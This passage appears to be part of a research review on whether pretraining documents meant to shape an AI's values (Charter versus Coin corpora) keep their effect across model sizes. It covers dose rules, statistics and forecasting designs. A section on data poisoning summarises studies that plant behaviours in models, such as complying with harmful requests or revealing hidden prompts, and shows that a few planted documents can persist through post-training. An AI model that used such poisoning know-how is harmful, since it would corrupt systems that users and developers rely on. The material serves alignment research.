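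| Tokens of documents | 4 billion parameters | 12 billion | 27 billion | 110 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 11 / 12 | 18 / 21 | | |
| 5 million | 11 / 10 | 39 / 29 | 48 / 40 | |
| 19 or 20 million | | 49 / 18 | 46 / 32 | 84 / 53 |
| 50 million | 12 / 9 | 65 / 22 | 62 / 26 | |
| 190 million | | | 75 / 43 | 90 / 37 |
| 1 billion | | | | 89 / no control |

The 20-million-token result for the largest model comes from an earlier training recipe, so it isn't fully comparable with the others.

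In the smallest model, the documents made a difference of at most 3 points. The model could do the task, since it followed the Charter at least 94% of the time when every fine-tuning example did, but it seems never to have acquired the preference from the documents. Before any training on assignments, the 4-billion-parameter model given 50 million tokens of Charter documents chose the Charter's crew 13% of the time and the cheapest crew 9%. With Coin documents, the figures were similar, at 16% and 14%. The 12-billion-parameter model already had a preference at that stage. It favoured the Charter's crew over the cheapest by 38% to 17% after Charter documents, and the cheapest crew over the Charter's by 37% to 24% after Coin documents.

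Baines and colleagues describe the smallest model as unaffected by midtraining at every dose, but their full results include one exception. When 2% of its fine-tuning examples favoured the Charter, the model with 50 million tokens of Charter documents followed it 26% of the time, against 11% for the control. In the other 11 comparisons between these two arms at this size, the gap never exceeded 3 points. The documents may have had a latent effect that only a few clear examples could bring out. Similarly, the safety text of Lu and colleagues affected refusals only during later training. With one run per cell, the exception could also be random variation between training runs.

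A researcher with only the smallest model would probably have concluded that the documents don't work. The effect is clear in the larger models, but it doesn't grow steadily with model size. At the three doses used with both the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models, the effect was 10, 31 and 43 points in the 12-billion model and 8, 14 and 36 in the 27-billion model. At 190 million tokens, it was 32 points in the 27-billion model and 53 in GLM-4.5-Air.

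The rise from 32 to 53 is well within what chance could produce if every arm varies as much as the controls did. The four 27-billion-parameter controls differed only in how much ordinary text they had received, yet their rates of following the Charter ranged from 26% to 43%, with a standard deviation of about 8 points. With that much variation in every arm, the difference between two effects has a standard deviation of about 15 points, because it involves four arms. The models compared also differ in developer, architecture and original pretraining, not just size.

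Size may matter more for whether the documents' effect persists after fine-tuning on conflicting examples. When 2% of the fine-tuning examples favoured profit, the rate of following the Charter in models trained on the Charter documents was 1 point above the control's in the 12-billion-parameter model at its highest dose, 5 points below in the 27-billion-parameter model, and 8 points above in GLM-4.5-Air. The models differed more in the opposite test, where 2% of examples favoured the Charter. There, 190 million tokens of Coin documents lowered the rate by 7 points in the 27-billion-parameter model and by 39 in GLM-4.5-Air. The 39-point drop is large enough to take seriously, but it comes from a single training run, and the drop at the lower dose was only 11 points.

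### Planted behaviours as an older series

Research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text in a corpus to make a model misbehave, provides another series of models of different sizes. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters and then applied SFT and DPO. They tried to plant four behaviours: producing useless output, favouring false beliefs, complying with harmful requests and revealing hidden prompts. When planted text made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, three of the four were still measurable after post-training. The simplest, producing useless output, persisted at 0.001%.

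These results show that, at more than one model size, pretraining can leave behaviours that ordinary post-training doesn't remove. They are weaker evidence about general dispositions, because an attacker can choose a narrow behaviour that post-training data don't cover, whereas a developer who wants an honest assistant needs a tendency that extends to situations nobody anticipated. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out that the earlier studies looked only at chatbots' text, and examines whether a planted action can also survive the training that turns a model into an agent.

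### The right dose for a larger model

Larger models usually train on more text, so "the same dose" of documents can mean either the same number of tokens or the same share of the training data. Suppose one model has a billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, and another has ten times as many of each. If both get a billion tokens of documents, the share falls from 1% to 0.1%, and a weaker effect in the larger model could come from its size or from dilution. If the share stays at 1%, the larger model gets 10 billion tokens of documents, and a stronger effect could come from its size or from the additional document tokens.

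Baines and colleagues used a third rule in their Python 4 experiments, increasing the dose in proportion to the number of parameters. The smaller models lost much more of what they had learned from the documents about the omitted rules, but they had also received fewer tokens of documents, so the design doesn't isolate the effect of size.

The evidence supports different rules for different behaviours. Lu and colleagues found that safety text protected refusals less as it became a smaller share of training, but Souly and colleagues (2025) report that a nearly constant number of documents can plant one narrow behaviour, even as the model and its corpus grow. The table applies several rules to a corpus of 10 trillion tokens.

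| Rule | Tokens of documents needed |
|---|---|
| 1%, the share in the main arms of Tice and colleagues | 100 billion |
| 0.1%, enough for three of the behaviours planted by Zhang and colleagues | 10 billion |
| 0.001%, enough for the simplest of them | 100 million |
| The same 500 million tokens as in the main experiment of Lu and colleagues | 500 million, or 0.005% |
| A fixed 500 documents of 1,000 tokens (an invented example) | 500,000, or 0.000005% |

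The first and last rows differ by a factor of 200,000. If the documents' share of the corpus matters, a developer would need about 18 times as many synthetic tokens as Tice and colleagues used, and small experiments that use a convenient number of documents would overstate the effect of the same documents in a large corpus. If the number of documents matters, results from small experiments would transfer much more easily, and a few web pages could affect even the largest models.

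The two findings may both be right, because behaviours differ in how much other text bears on them. As a simple model, let D be the amount of intervention text, T the size of the whole corpus, and q the share of the corpus that teaches something else about the same behaviour. The intervention's share of the relevant text is

D/(D + qT).

If a behaviour depends on a phrase that appears only in the new documents, q is zero and the size of the corpus makes no difference, provided the model sees enough of those documents to learn the behaviour. But writing about how AIs behave is common. If it makes up 1% of the corpus, 500 million tokens of new documents would be about 9% of the relevant text in a corpus of 500 billion tokens, but only 0.5% in a corpus of 10 trillion.

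Timing also matters. In Lu and colleagues' order test, ordinary web text cancelled the benefit of earlier safety text. To separate the effect of model size from that of dose, a series needs at least two doses at each size, one with the same number of tokens across sizes and one with the same share of the training data.

### What else changes in the largest models

A series that varies only size misses much of what distinguishes large companies' models from research models. Companies use far more reinforcement learning, which could amplify a difference between arms or replace it with behaviour that earns reward. Large models also often reason before answering. If a series tests small models on immediate answers and large ones on reasoned answers, a change in the effect could come from the reasoning rather than the size. Testing the large models both ways would show how much the reasoning contributes.

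The length of pretraining also differs. Wang and colleagues trained most of their models on 20 tokens per parameter, Magnusson and colleagues used 100, and Luo and colleagues trained their 2-billion-parameter model on about 700. Luo and colleagues used only 20 when they compared optimisers and number formats, because they could not feasibly run every comparison at full length. Springer and colleagues (2025) report that models pretrained for very long can become harder to fine-tune. Identical post-training may therefore affect two models of the same size differently if one was pretrained for longer, and a series in which larger models also train on more tokens per parameter would mix the effects of size and pretraining length.

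Few tests suit models of every size. Small models often can't complete a long task with tools, so researchers can't use one to test whether they would deceive someone during it. Simple questions may leave a large model almost no room to improve. GPT-5.2, for example, scored near-perfectly on the two-option questions of Tice and colleagues. One solution is to give small and medium models a simple test, and medium and large models a harder one. Comparing the medium models' results on both would then show whether the two tests measure similar effects.

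OpenAI's midtraining result can't serve as the largest point in a series that starts with the models of Tice and colleagues, because the two experiments differed in many ways besides model size.

### What would count as evidence of transfer

The most convincing evidence would be a correct prediction of the effect at a larger size. Researchers could train both arms at several small sizes, publish their forecast, and only then train the larger pair. The forecast should include a range for the size of the effect, because a random guess about which arm will win has a 50% chance of being right. With five separate pairs of corpora, the chance of guessing every winner correctly falls to about 3%.

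Forecasting the size of the effect takes more models than most studies have. A simple approach is to fit a line,

Δ(N) = a + b log N,

where b is the change in the effect for each fixed multiple of size. With one pair of arms at each of three sizes, the 95% interval for b extends 12.7 standard errors in each direction, because three points barely determine how much the results scatter around a line. With five sizes, it extends 3.2. The line also assumes a steady change, and the crew task gives some reason to doubt that, since the effect was nearly absent at 4 billion parameters and large at 12 billion. A forecast from models below such a threshold would miss the effect entirely.

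The training settings that O'Brien and colleagues chose for one model in their quarantine experiments worked poorly at other sizes. Tuning the settings separately for each arm at each size would reduce the risk of mistaking the effect of a poor learning rate for an effect of scale. Repeating the smaller runs a few times would show how much results vary from run to run at those sizes, though larger models may vary by a different amount.

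Companies could test such forecasts without pretraining two large models from scratch. They could fork one of their own models late in pretraining, add the documents to one branch and matched neutral text to the other, and put both through their usual post-training. This would test only the effect of documents added late in pretraining, so the documents would have to be added at the same stage in the smaller models of the series.
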